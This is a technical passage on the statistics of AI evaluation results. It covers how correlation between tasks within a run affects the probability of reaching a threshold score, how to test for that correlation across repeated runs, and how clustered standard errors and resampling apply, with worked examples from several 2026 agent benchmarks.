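Bounds that allow any dependence between tasks are often too wide to support a decision. To get a single probability, an evaluator has to assume a model of that dependence. Two common models assume that each run has its own conditions, and that the tasks are independent once those conditions are fixed.

The beta-binomial distribution applies to tasks of equal difficulty. At the start of each run, it draws one success rate Q from a beta distribution with parameters a and b, and every task in the run then has that rate. (The hierarchical model for estimating success rates also used a beta distribution, but there each task had its own rate.) The overall success rate and the correlation are

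p = a/(a + b) and ρ = 1/(a + b + 1),

and the probability of a score of k is

P(S = k) = C(n, k) × B(k + a, n − k + b)/B(a, b),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks from n and B is the beta function. For a success rate of 0.4 and a correlation of 0.1, a is 3.6 and b is 5.4. With 40 tasks, the probability of a score of at least 20 is then 0.305, the same as the normal approximation to three decimal places. The model dates from a 1948 paper by Skellam, according to Kadane (2014), in *Sums of Possibly Associated Bernoulli Variables*.

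The one-factor normal model also handles tasks of unequal difficulty. Each task has a hidden quantity

Y_i = √r V + √(1 − r) ε_i,

where V is the same for all tasks in a run, ε_i is specific to the task, and all of them are independent standard normal variables. The system completes task i if Y_i is below a cutoff chosen to give the success rate p_i. The number r is the correlation between the hidden quantities of two tasks. In the version for loans, a borrower defaults when the value of its assets falls below a cutoff, and V represents the state of the economy. Frey and McNeil show that two widely used industry models, KMV and CreditMetrics, have this normal structure, though they allow several common factors.

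Once V is fixed, the tasks are independent with success rates

Φ((Φ⁻¹(p_i) − √r V)/√(1 − r)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The evaluator can therefore run the usual recursion for many values of V and average the results. In the running example with r = 0.2, a run one standard deviation better than average has success rates of 0.97, 0.78, 0.59, 0.33 and 0.18. A run one standard deviation worse has rates of 0.82, 0.41, 0.22, 0.07 and 0.03. Averaged over all runs, the system completes at least three tasks with probability 0.376, at least four with probability 0.111, and all five with probability 0.015.

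Neither model can represent negative correlation, which can arise when tasks compete for a shared budget. If all tasks share the rate Q, the covariance of any two is the variance of Q, which is never negative. Kadane proposes the Conway–Maxwell-binomial distribution because it allows correlation of either sign. *The Conway-Maxwell-Poisson distribution* (2015) extends it to unequal tasks by multiplying each Poisson-binomial probability P(S = k) by C(n, k)^(ν−1) and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Values of ν above 1 make middling scores more likely, as negative correlation does, and values below 1 make extreme scores more likely. However, the p_i in the formula are no longer the success rates. Using the running example's rates as the p_i with ν = 0.5 lowers the expected score from 2.2 to 2.11, so an evaluator would have to adjust the p_i until the model reproduced the observed rates.

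The tasks in a large suite also can't all be strongly negatively correlated with each other. Variance can't be negative, so a correlation shared by all pairs of n tasks must be at least −1/(n − 1), which is about −0.026 for 40 tasks.

### Equal correlations with different tails

Two suites can have the same success rates and the same pairwise correlations but very different threshold probabilities. The table compares several models of 40 tasks, each with a success rate of 0.4. In every row except the first, each pair of tasks has a correlation of exactly 0.1.

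| Model | P(S ≥ 20) | P(S ≥ 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tasks | 0.130 | under 0.0001 |
| Beta-binomial | 0.305 | 0.029 |
| One-factor normal | 0.304 | 0.030 |
| Two equally common kinds of run | 0.403 | 0.004 |
| One common outcome in 10% of runs | 0.157 | 0.040 |

In the fourth row, the success rate is 0.555 in half of all runs and 0.245 in the other half. In the last row, the tasks are independent in 90% of runs, but in the remaining 10% the system either completes them all, with probability 0.4, or fails them all. This model has the smallest effect at a threshold of 20 and the largest at 30.

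The differences arise because a pairwise correlation only determines the probability that the system completes both of two given tasks. In a model with a shared success rate Q, that probability is the average of Q², while the probability of completing 20 given tasks is the average of Q^20. Models with the same averages of Q and Q² can have different averages of Q^20, because the average of Q^20 depends mostly on how often Q is very high.

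Without a shared-rate model, the range of possible threshold probabilities is wider still. Fontana and colleagues show that when the success rate and correlation are fixed, the extreme cases put all the probability on at most three scores. For the 40 tasks, a search among these cases gives a range of 0 to 0.746 for the probability of reaching a threshold of 20. The probability is zero if, for example, the score is always 0, 16 or 19, in suitable proportions. In that example, positive correlation lowers the threshold probability even though the expected score is well below the threshold, so positive correlation alone does not guarantee the usual direction of the error. If the evaluator did not know the correlation, the range would be only slightly wider, from 0 to 0.8.

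Fontana and colleagues also calculated that, in a portfolio of 100 loans with a default probability of 26.6% and a correlation of 1/6, the 90th percentile of the number of defaults could be anywhere from 21 to 82. The beta-binomial distribution gives 53.

Frey and McNeil compared four models of loan defaults, including the beta-binomial and the one-factor normal, at the same default probability and correlation. The models began to diverge noticeably only around the 99th percentile, and Frey and McNeil concluded, more reassuringly, that the choice between them was of minor practical importance. The close agreement between the two models in the table fits this finding. But in all four models the shared default probability varies smoothly, so the finding doesn't extend to the last two rows, where conditions change abruptly.

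Real data may not fit a smooth model either. *Correlation Structures of Correlated Binomial Models and Implied Default Distribution* compares both standard models with a distribution of defaults among 50 companies inferred from market prices in August 2005. All three distributions had a default probability of 1.65% and a correlation of 6.55%, but the market-implied distribution had a different tail from either model.

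The likely cause of the correlation is therefore a better guide to choosing a model than the correlation's size. A smoothly varying success rate is plausible if a server gradually slows down as traffic increases. If an internet connection either works or fails for a whole run, a model with two kinds of run is more realistic, and the evaluator can calculate the threshold probability for each kind separately.

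### Limits on the correlation between easy and hard tasks

The formula with a single correlation ρ assumes equal success rates. When the rates differ, some correlations are impossible. In the running example, the easiest task has a success rate of 0.9 and the hardest a rate of 0.1. The system can complete both in at most 10% of runs, because it completes the hardest in only 10%. If the tasks were independent, it would complete both in 9%, so the covariance is at most 0.10 − 0.09 = 0.01. Each task has a variance of 0.09, which limits the correlation to 0.01/0.09 ≈ 0.11.

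*Temperature Anomalies and Climate Physical Risk in Portfolio Construction* (2026) proves the general limit for two yes/no variables:

ρ_max = (min(p_1, p_2) − p_1p_2)/√(p_1(1 − p_1)p_2(1 − p_2)).

The correlation between two tasks can reach 1 only when their success rates are equal. For the tasks with rates of 0.6 and 0.4, the upper limit is 0.67. The lower limit can be much further from zero than the upper limit. For example, the easiest and hardest tasks would have a correlation of −1 if the system completed the hardest task in exactly the runs in which it failed the easiest.

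A correlation of 0.11 is therefore weak for two tasks with equal success rates, but it is the maximum possible for the easiest and hardest tasks, where it means that the system never completes the hardest without also completing the easiest. The example with good and bad runs reaches this maximum because the easiest task always succeeds in good runs and the hardest always fails in bad ones. No system could have a correlation of 0.2 between every pair of tasks in the running example, because the correlation between the easiest and hardest cannot exceed 0.11.

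The one-factor normal model avoids this problem because its parameter r is a correlation between hidden quantities and can take any value from 0 up to 1, whatever the success rates are. The correlation between outcomes then differs from pair to pair. With r = 0.2, it is 0.12 for the tasks with rates of 0.6 and 0.4 but only 0.06 for the easiest and hardest. Palaisti points out that even when all tasks are equally difficult, the correlation between outcomes can change with the success rate while r stays constant. If an evaluator measures a correlation of 0.1 between outcomes and enters it as r, the model will contain too little correlation. For the 40 tasks with a success rate of 0.4, r has to be about 0.16 to give a correlation of 0.1 between outcomes.

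## Testing for correlation in AI evaluation results

An evaluator can test whether tasks are independent by running the whole suite repeatedly. If successes cluster in the same runs, the score varies more from run to run than it would if the tasks were independent with the same per-task success rates. The calculation is simple, but the test needs many runs. Several published studies of repeated attempts measure a different kind of dependence from the one that affects the probability of reaching a threshold on a fixed suite.

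### Comparing two variances

Testing for correlation requires the full table of results, with one row for each run and one column for each task. Success rates are column averages, so they aren't enough on their own. The invented table below has ten runs of five tasks, and its success frequencies match the rates in the running example.

| Run | Task 1 (0.9) | Task 2 (0.6) | Task 3 (0.4) | Task 4 (0.2) | Task 5 (0.1) | Score |
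|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The first variance is the observed variance V of the ten scores in the last column. The squared distances of the scores from their average of 2.2 add up to 13.6, and dividing by R − 1 = 9 gives V = 1.51.

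The second is the variance that independent tasks would have, estimated from the success frequencies:

W = R/(R − 1) × Σ p̂_i(1 − p̂_i) = 10/9 × 0.82 = 0.91.

The factor R/(R − 1) is the correction for few attempts, without which independent tasks would appear to be correlated.

V − W is exactly twice the sum of the sample covariances of all pairs of tasks. In this table, V is 1.66 times W. With n tasks, the ratio of the average covariance to the average variance is (V/W − 1)/(n − 1), which is 0.16 here. If the tasks are equally difficult, this ratio is the average correlation between them.

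Using the average success rate to calculate the second variance can hide a correlation. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) describes a coding agent that attempted 150 tasks eight times each. It succeeded every time on 77 tasks, never on 28, and sometimes on the other 45. Its overall success rate was 0.68, which would give a variance of 32.6 if all 150 tasks were equally difficult. But only the 45 mixed tasks contribute to W, which must therefore lie between 5.6 and 12.9. Correlation could more than double the variance of this agent's score without raising it to 32.6.

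### Shuffling the columns

V is sometimes well above W by chance, even when tasks are independent. To find out how often, an evaluator can shuffle each column separately, which keeps each task's number of successes but assigns them to random runs. Shuffling removes any link between tasks and leaves W unchanged. The evaluator repeats this thousands of times and records how often V is at least as large as in the original table.

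For the table above, the exact answer is 11%, so a variance of 1.51 is weak evidence of correlation, even though it is well above 0.91.

The evaluator can use other statistics in the same way, such as the share of runs that reach the threshold. In the original table, four runs in ten score at least 3, a share of 0.4. The average share over all possible shuffles is 0.359. This equals the plug-in estimate from the recursion because shuffling makes the tasks independent at their observed frequencies.

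This second statistic, the share of runs that reach the threshold, can detect dependence that leaves the variance unchanged. For example, three tasks can be independent in pairs but not together, or positive and negative correlations can cancel when summed. In most other cases, the share is less sensitive than the variance because it ignores how far each score is from the threshold.

### How many runs the test needs

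In a shuffled table, the sample correlation between any two columns averages zero and has a variance of 1/(R − 1). Adding up all the pairs gives the standard deviation of V as a share of W:

√(2/(R − 1)) × √(1 − Σ v_i²/(Σ v_i)²),

where v_i is the variance of task i. The second factor is close to 1 in a large suite. The relative error is then about 71% for 5 runs, 47% for 10 and 20% for 50. More tasks do not reduce it.

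A correlation of 0.01 between every pair of 40 tasks raises the variance by 39%, since 1 + 39 × 0.01 = 1.39. This increase is about half the relative error of a variance estimate from five runs. The next table gives the approximate probability that the test detects a correlation, assuming a 5% risk of a false alarm and scores that roughly follow a bell curve.

| Correlation, 40 tasks | Variance multiplied by | 5 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs | 50 runs |
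|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.39 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| 0.05 | 2.95 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.95 | over 0.99 |
| 0.10 | 4.90 | 0.75 | 0.94 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |

An evaluator would need about 110 runs for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.01. Even this small correlation raises the probability of reaching a threshold of 20 successes from 0.13 to about 0.17 if each of the 40 tasks has a success rate of 0.4.

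Rare causes of correlation are harder to detect than the table suggests. If a server fails in one run out of ten, five runs include no failure 59% of the time, and ten runs include none 35% of the time. When no failure occurs, the tasks look independent in the evaluator's results.

A test for correlation can be much more effective on a group of tasks with a suspected common cause than on the whole suite. Suppose 10 of the 40 tasks use the same server and each pair of them has a correlation of 0.1, while all other pairs are independent. If the tasks are equally difficult, the correlation raises the variance of the whole score by only 22.5%, and a test using 50 runs detects it 28% of the time. The variance of the score on the 10 tasks alone rises by 90%, which a test using 50 runs detects about 94% of the time. The evaluator has to choose the group before seeing the results, because some group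 will look correlated by chance if enough are tried.

Reading logs and transcripts can reveal a common cause without a variance test. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov et al., 2026) describes a benchmark for coding assistants on which the model Kimi K2.6 came last. Reviews of its transcripts found malformed tool calls in 20 of 21 cases, and the researchers traced these calls to a parsing fault at the company that served the model. If a fault like this were present in some runs and repaired in others, results on nearly every task would rise and fall together.

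### What counts as a run

Each row of the table has to come from a single run in which the tasks shared the conditions they would share in the actual evaluation. If an evaluator attempts the first task ten times on Monday and the second ten times on Tuesday, the results can still be arranged in ten rows, but the pairing within each row is arbitrary. A server problem on Monday would then lower the first task's success rate without producing any correlation in the table.

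Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, tested 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five attempts per problem and prompt. They sent all the attempts for a given model and prompt as one batch job and do not know in what order the provider processed them, so the run number is only a label on a request. They note that comparing run labels cannot detect drift over time or any coupling that was constant across the runs.

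*Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the same difficulty with its rounds. In each of its 32 tasks, an agent speeds up a scientific program, and the reward is the share of running time saved. In version 1.0, eight agents made three attempts at each task. The researchers grouped the attempts by the order in which they finished, so the first round contains the first attempt to finish on each task, the second round contains the second, and so on. Two attempts in the same round may have run under quite different conditions, which would hide run-to-run correlation.

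Across these rounds, the standard deviation of an agent's average reward ranged from 0.6 to 3.9 percentage points. The reward on a single task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average, depending on the agent. If the tasks were independent, the expected standard deviation of the average reward would be at least 1.2 to 2.3 points, which is the single-task variation divided by √32. The highest observed value, 3.9, could be due to chance, because a variance estimated from three rounds has a relative error of 100%. At least one of eight agents would show such a large excess by chance about 40% of the time.

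Scoring the same programs repeatedly can help show how much of the noise comes from scoring. For version 1.1 of the benchmark, Liu and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra three times and scored each of its finished programs twice more. The standard deviation was 2.5 points between independent runs and 1.45 points between repeated scorings of the same programs, so scoring accounted for about a third of the variance. This share is very uncertain, with a 95% interval for the ratio of the two variances from 0.07 to 3.30. Scoring noise can cause correlation if it comes from a machine that is slow for a whole run, and repeating only the scoring is a way to look for this without running the model again.

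### Repeated runs of coding agents

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports a larger set of runs, with 12 combinations of model, agent program and sampling temperature each run ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each combination's score had a standard deviation between 0.7 and 1.8 percentage points. The paper studies noise in benchmark scores, not correlation, but its figures allow a rough version of the variance test.

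For one agent, based on the model DeepSWE-preview, the average chance of at least one success in five attempts at a task was 52.9%, and the average chance of five successes was 15.5%. The difference, 37.4%, is the average chance of a mixed result. For a task with success rate p and variance v = p(1 − p), that chance is

1 − p⁵ − (1 − p)⁵ = 5v(1 − v).

Since v is at most ¼, this lies between 3.75v and 5v. The average variance per task is therefore between 0.075 and 0.100, so 500 independent tasks would give a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.4 points, compared with the observed 1.5.

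The same calculation for a second agent, based on Devstral-2, gives 1.0 to 1.2 points, and the observed value was 1.1. Both agents' results are consistent with independent tasks. Ten runs leave a wide margin of error, but with 500 tasks, even an average correlation of 0.01 would multiply the variance by about six. A correlation that large is therefore unlikely for either agent. Correlation caused by rare failures, or by conditions that did not change during the ten runs, could still have gone undetected.

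Bjarnason and colleagues also found a mechanism that would produce mostly independent noise. Two attempts at the same task usually diverged within the first 1% of the text, even when the model was set to always choose the most likely next token. In one case, a small wording difference at the 94th token led the two attempts to start with different searches, and eventually one failed and the other succeeded. Such chance differences arise separately in each task, so they give no reason to expect successes to cluster in particular runs.

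The AgentLens study has too few repeated runs for a useful test of correlation. Podivilov and colleagues ran GLM-5.1 five times on 32 test points, which combine 16 scenarios with two types of simulated user.

| Successes in five runs | Number of test points |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 15 |

Sixteen of the 32 points had mixed results. Their variances, corrected for the five runs, add up to W = 4.1, so if results were independent, the standard deviation would be about 2.0 successes per run. This part of the calculation uses only the variation within each task, so it doesn't measure correlation between tasks.

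The other half of the test requires the number of successes in each run. The overall quality index averages these checks with five other measures and had a standard deviation of 0.94. The researchers attribute 60.5% of its variance to the checks. If that share refers to the variance of the checks alone, the number of successes per run had a standard deviation of about 1.4. That is below the prediction, but with only five runs, the true variance could be about four times W, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.1.

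*ScienceIDE* (2026) also reports variation within tasks. Among agents with complete results, 28% of model-task pairs had at least one success and one failure in the first three attempts, ranging from 8 of 85 tasks for GPT-6 Astra to 33 of 85 for a Gemini model. These mixed results show that not every success rate is 0 or 1, but they would be equally common whether or not the successes clustered in the same runs.

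In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) ran each of 432 agent configurations five times on each of four scientific tasks. Among genuine attempts, about 54% of the variance in outcomes was between repeated runs of the same configuration. Each run covered a single task, so the study has no whole-suite scores to compare. The remaining 46% is still relevant if an evaluator lets the configuration vary. The amount of information the agent received about the task had a larger effect than its time limit or model size. If that information differed between whole runs of a suite, the success rates on many tasks could change together.

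### Overdispersion within tasks

Several 2026 papers report overdispersion, meaning that repeated results vary more than independent attempts with fixed success rates would produce. *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek, ICML 2026 workshop) analyses results on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use software tools. It replaces the Rasch model's binomial distribution with a beta-binomial, whose extra parameter κ allows for more variation. This markedly improved the fit on both benchmarks. The ranking of agents hardly changed, but standard methods had substantially underestimated the uncertainty.

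A beta-binomial distribution can fit better even when attempts are independent, if the predicted success rates are wrong. Suppose the Rasch model predicts a success rate of 0.5 for an agent on two tasks, but the true rates are 0.9 and 0.1 because the agent has an unusual mix of skills. Ten independent attempts at each task would typically give nine successes on the first and one on the second. Those counts vary far more than a binomial distribution with a rate of 0.5 predicts, so κ would indicate overdispersion. If an evaluator measured each success rate directly, the Poisson-binomial calculation would be correct.

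*HoF-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI systems can rediscover real software vulnerabilities. A Rasch model predicted held-out results much better with a beta-binomial distribution than with a binomial one, by 155 units of log predictive density (standard error 21). *HoF-Bench* concludes that repeated attempts are more correlated than binomial sampling allows. This correlation is between attempts at the same vulnerability, so it could make ten attempts less useful than the one-in-ten formula implies, but it would not by itself make different tasks succeed in the same run.

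Intraclass correlation is also easy to misread. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for judging how consistent an agent is, and defines it as the share of total variance that comes from differences between tasks. Zhou and colleagues found a median of 0.74 on their programming problems, mainly because the average model either succeeded on all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. In the running example, the intraclass correlation is 0.33 even though the tasks are independent.

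A threshold calculation must account for dependence between tasks within a run, but some statistical models assume there is none. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026), which fits mixtures of beta distributions to small numbers of attempts, lists conditional independence among its limitations. Such a model can estimate success rates well, but its good fit is not evidence that the tasks are independent within a run.

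### Correlation across models and agents

Correlation between the results of different models can suggest which tasks have something in common. In *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, Ududec used the data behind METR's time horizons to compare each model's results with METR's predictions, then calculated how the errors were correlated. The errors were correlated in blocks, both between models and between tasks.

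Ududec then fitted a different model, which treats a long task as many necessary steps and multiplies the probabilities of completing each one to get the probability of success. The blocks of correlated AI models disappeared, but the blocks of correlated tasks remained, and he did not know why. One possibility is that some tasks require a skill that the fitted model leaves out, so an AI model that does unexpectedly well on one also does well on the others. The blocks would be a reasonable way to choose groups for a variance test, but they are evidence of cross-model correlation and do not show that one AI model's successes cluster within runs.

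*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) directly tests whether agents fail independently. When two agents used the same AI model, the first failed 39.4% of missions and the second 37.2%. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 14.6% of missions, but both failed on 36.3%, a correlation of 0.92. Failures were strongly associated even when the agents used models from different vendors. In the weakest case, the odds that one agent failed were about 18 times as high when the other had failed.

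These figures are a strong argument against using a second agent as an independent check. They are much weaker evidence about a score on a fixed suite, because they pool many missions. If 37% of missions were impossible and the rest easy, two agents would nearly always fail on the same missions, even if chance affected each attempt independently. Repeating each mission many times would distinguish the effect of its difficulty from that of a shared cause that varies between runs.

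Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, considered what more tasks can achieve when another source of variation affects them all. They analysed 22 agent benchmarks and separated the effect of the AI model from that of the scaffold (the agent program around it). Their measure of reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between models. With unlimited tasks and n_a scaffolds, its highest possible value on one benchmark is

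σ_M² / (σ_M² + σ_MA²/n_a),

where σ_M² is the variance between models and σ_MA² measures how much a model's advantage depends on the scaffold. Even infinitely many similar tasks would improve the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.097. Only more scaffolds reduce the second term.

A threshold for one fixed combination of model and scaffold does not have this problem, and Hardy and colleagues found that rankings of such combinations were very reliable, with reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99. But correlation between runs similarly limits how much adding tasks can help when evaluating a single system.

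### Clustered standard errors

Researchers had addressed a different kind of dependence before these studies. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derived clustered standard errors for AI evaluations. They apply when a benchmark contains groups of related questions, such as several about the same passage. If s_i is the score on question i and s̄ is the average over n questions, the estimated variance of the average is

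(1/n²) Σ_c (Σ_{i in c} (s_i − s̄))²,

where c runs over the groups. Scores that are high or low together within a group make the inner sums larger. With 40 questions in groups of four and a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the variance is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 times as large as for unrelated questions, and the standard error is about 1.6 times as large.

This correction, which groups results by passage, estimates how much the score might change with a new sample of passages. On a fixed suite, where the passages stay the same, it would exaggerate the uncertainty. It also wouldn't account for a connection failure that lowers the score on every passage in one run.

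Zhou and colleagues measured how much this distinction matters. They pooled all 495 attempts by a model as if they were independent draws with one success rate, and compared the resulting interval with the correct one for each purpose. The pooled interval was typically about half as wide as it should have been for generalising to new problems, and was about twice as wide as necessary for the same 99 problems.

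The clustering formula can also correct for run-to-run correlation if each group is a whole run instead of a passage. It then gives approximately V/R for the variance of the average score over R runs. In the ten-run table, the standard error of the average score is 0.39 when calculated from V and 0.30 from W. This use of the formula requires several complete runs.

### Reporting a threshold probability when runs are few

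The share of runs that reach the threshold estimates the threshold probability without assuming anything about how the tasks depend on one another. In the ten-run table, this share is 0.40, with an exact 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.74. The recursion gives 0.359, and its assumption of independence makes the estimate only slightly more precise. In the running example with ten runs, the plug-in estimate has a standard deviation of 0.13, compared with 0.15 for the observed share.

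The observed share is much less useful for rare outcomes. If the tasks are independent, the system completes all five in 0.4% of runs, so it would almost always fail to do so in any of ten runs. The evaluator then needs a model of the dependence between tasks, or at least a range of plausible models.

Resampling whole runs preserves any correlation between tasks, whereas resampling each task separately would again assume independence. To estimate the uncertainty in an average score, the evaluator draws R rows from the table at random, with repeats allowed, averages their scores, and does this many times. The method is unreliable with few runs, since five runs allow only 126 different samples, and none can contain a kind of run that has not yet occurred. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, even intervals from resampling five attempts separately for each of 99 problems contained the true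 average only 86% to 91% of the time, instead of the intended 95%.

If the evaluator knows that dependence is confined to certain groups of tasks, they can get a more precise estimate by treating each group as a single item. Suppose the second and third tasks in the ten-run table share a database, and the other tasks are independent. The system completed neither task in three runs, one in four, and both in three. The evaluator can treat the pair as one item worth 0, 1 or 2 points, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and run the recursion as for a question with partial credit. This gives a threshold probability of 0.385 instead of 0.359. In a larger suite, the evaluator can also build artificial runs by taking each group's results from a randomly chosen real run.

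When no grouping is known, the evaluator can calculate the largest correlation consistent with the runs and report the threshold probability for correlations up to that value. The table below does this for 40 tasks with a success rate of 0.4 and a threshold of 20, assuming the observed variance equals the variance expected under independence. The middle column gives the upper end of an approximate 95% interval for the correlation. The last column uses the normal approximation.

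| Runs | Largest correlation still plausible | Threshold probability, from no correlation to the largest |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.13 to 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.13 to 0.27 |
| 20 | 0.03 | 0.13 to 0.22 |
| 50 | 0.014 | 0.13 to 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.009 | 0.13 to 0.17 |

Finding no significant correlation in a test on five runs therefore does not justify reporting 0.13 alone. The ranges also vary with the form of the dependence, so an evaluator who suspects a particular cause, such as a connection that fails completely, should add a calculation for that case.

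An evaluator cannot estimate the correlation from a single run. If the success rates come from earlier separate tests, the evaluator can still report bounds that hold for any dependence between tasks, which are 0.067 and 0.65 in the running example. If a safety decision would be the same at both bounds, it does not require a correlation estimate. Otherwise, more whole runs are more useful than more attempts at individual tasks, because they improve the estimates of both the success rates and the correlation.
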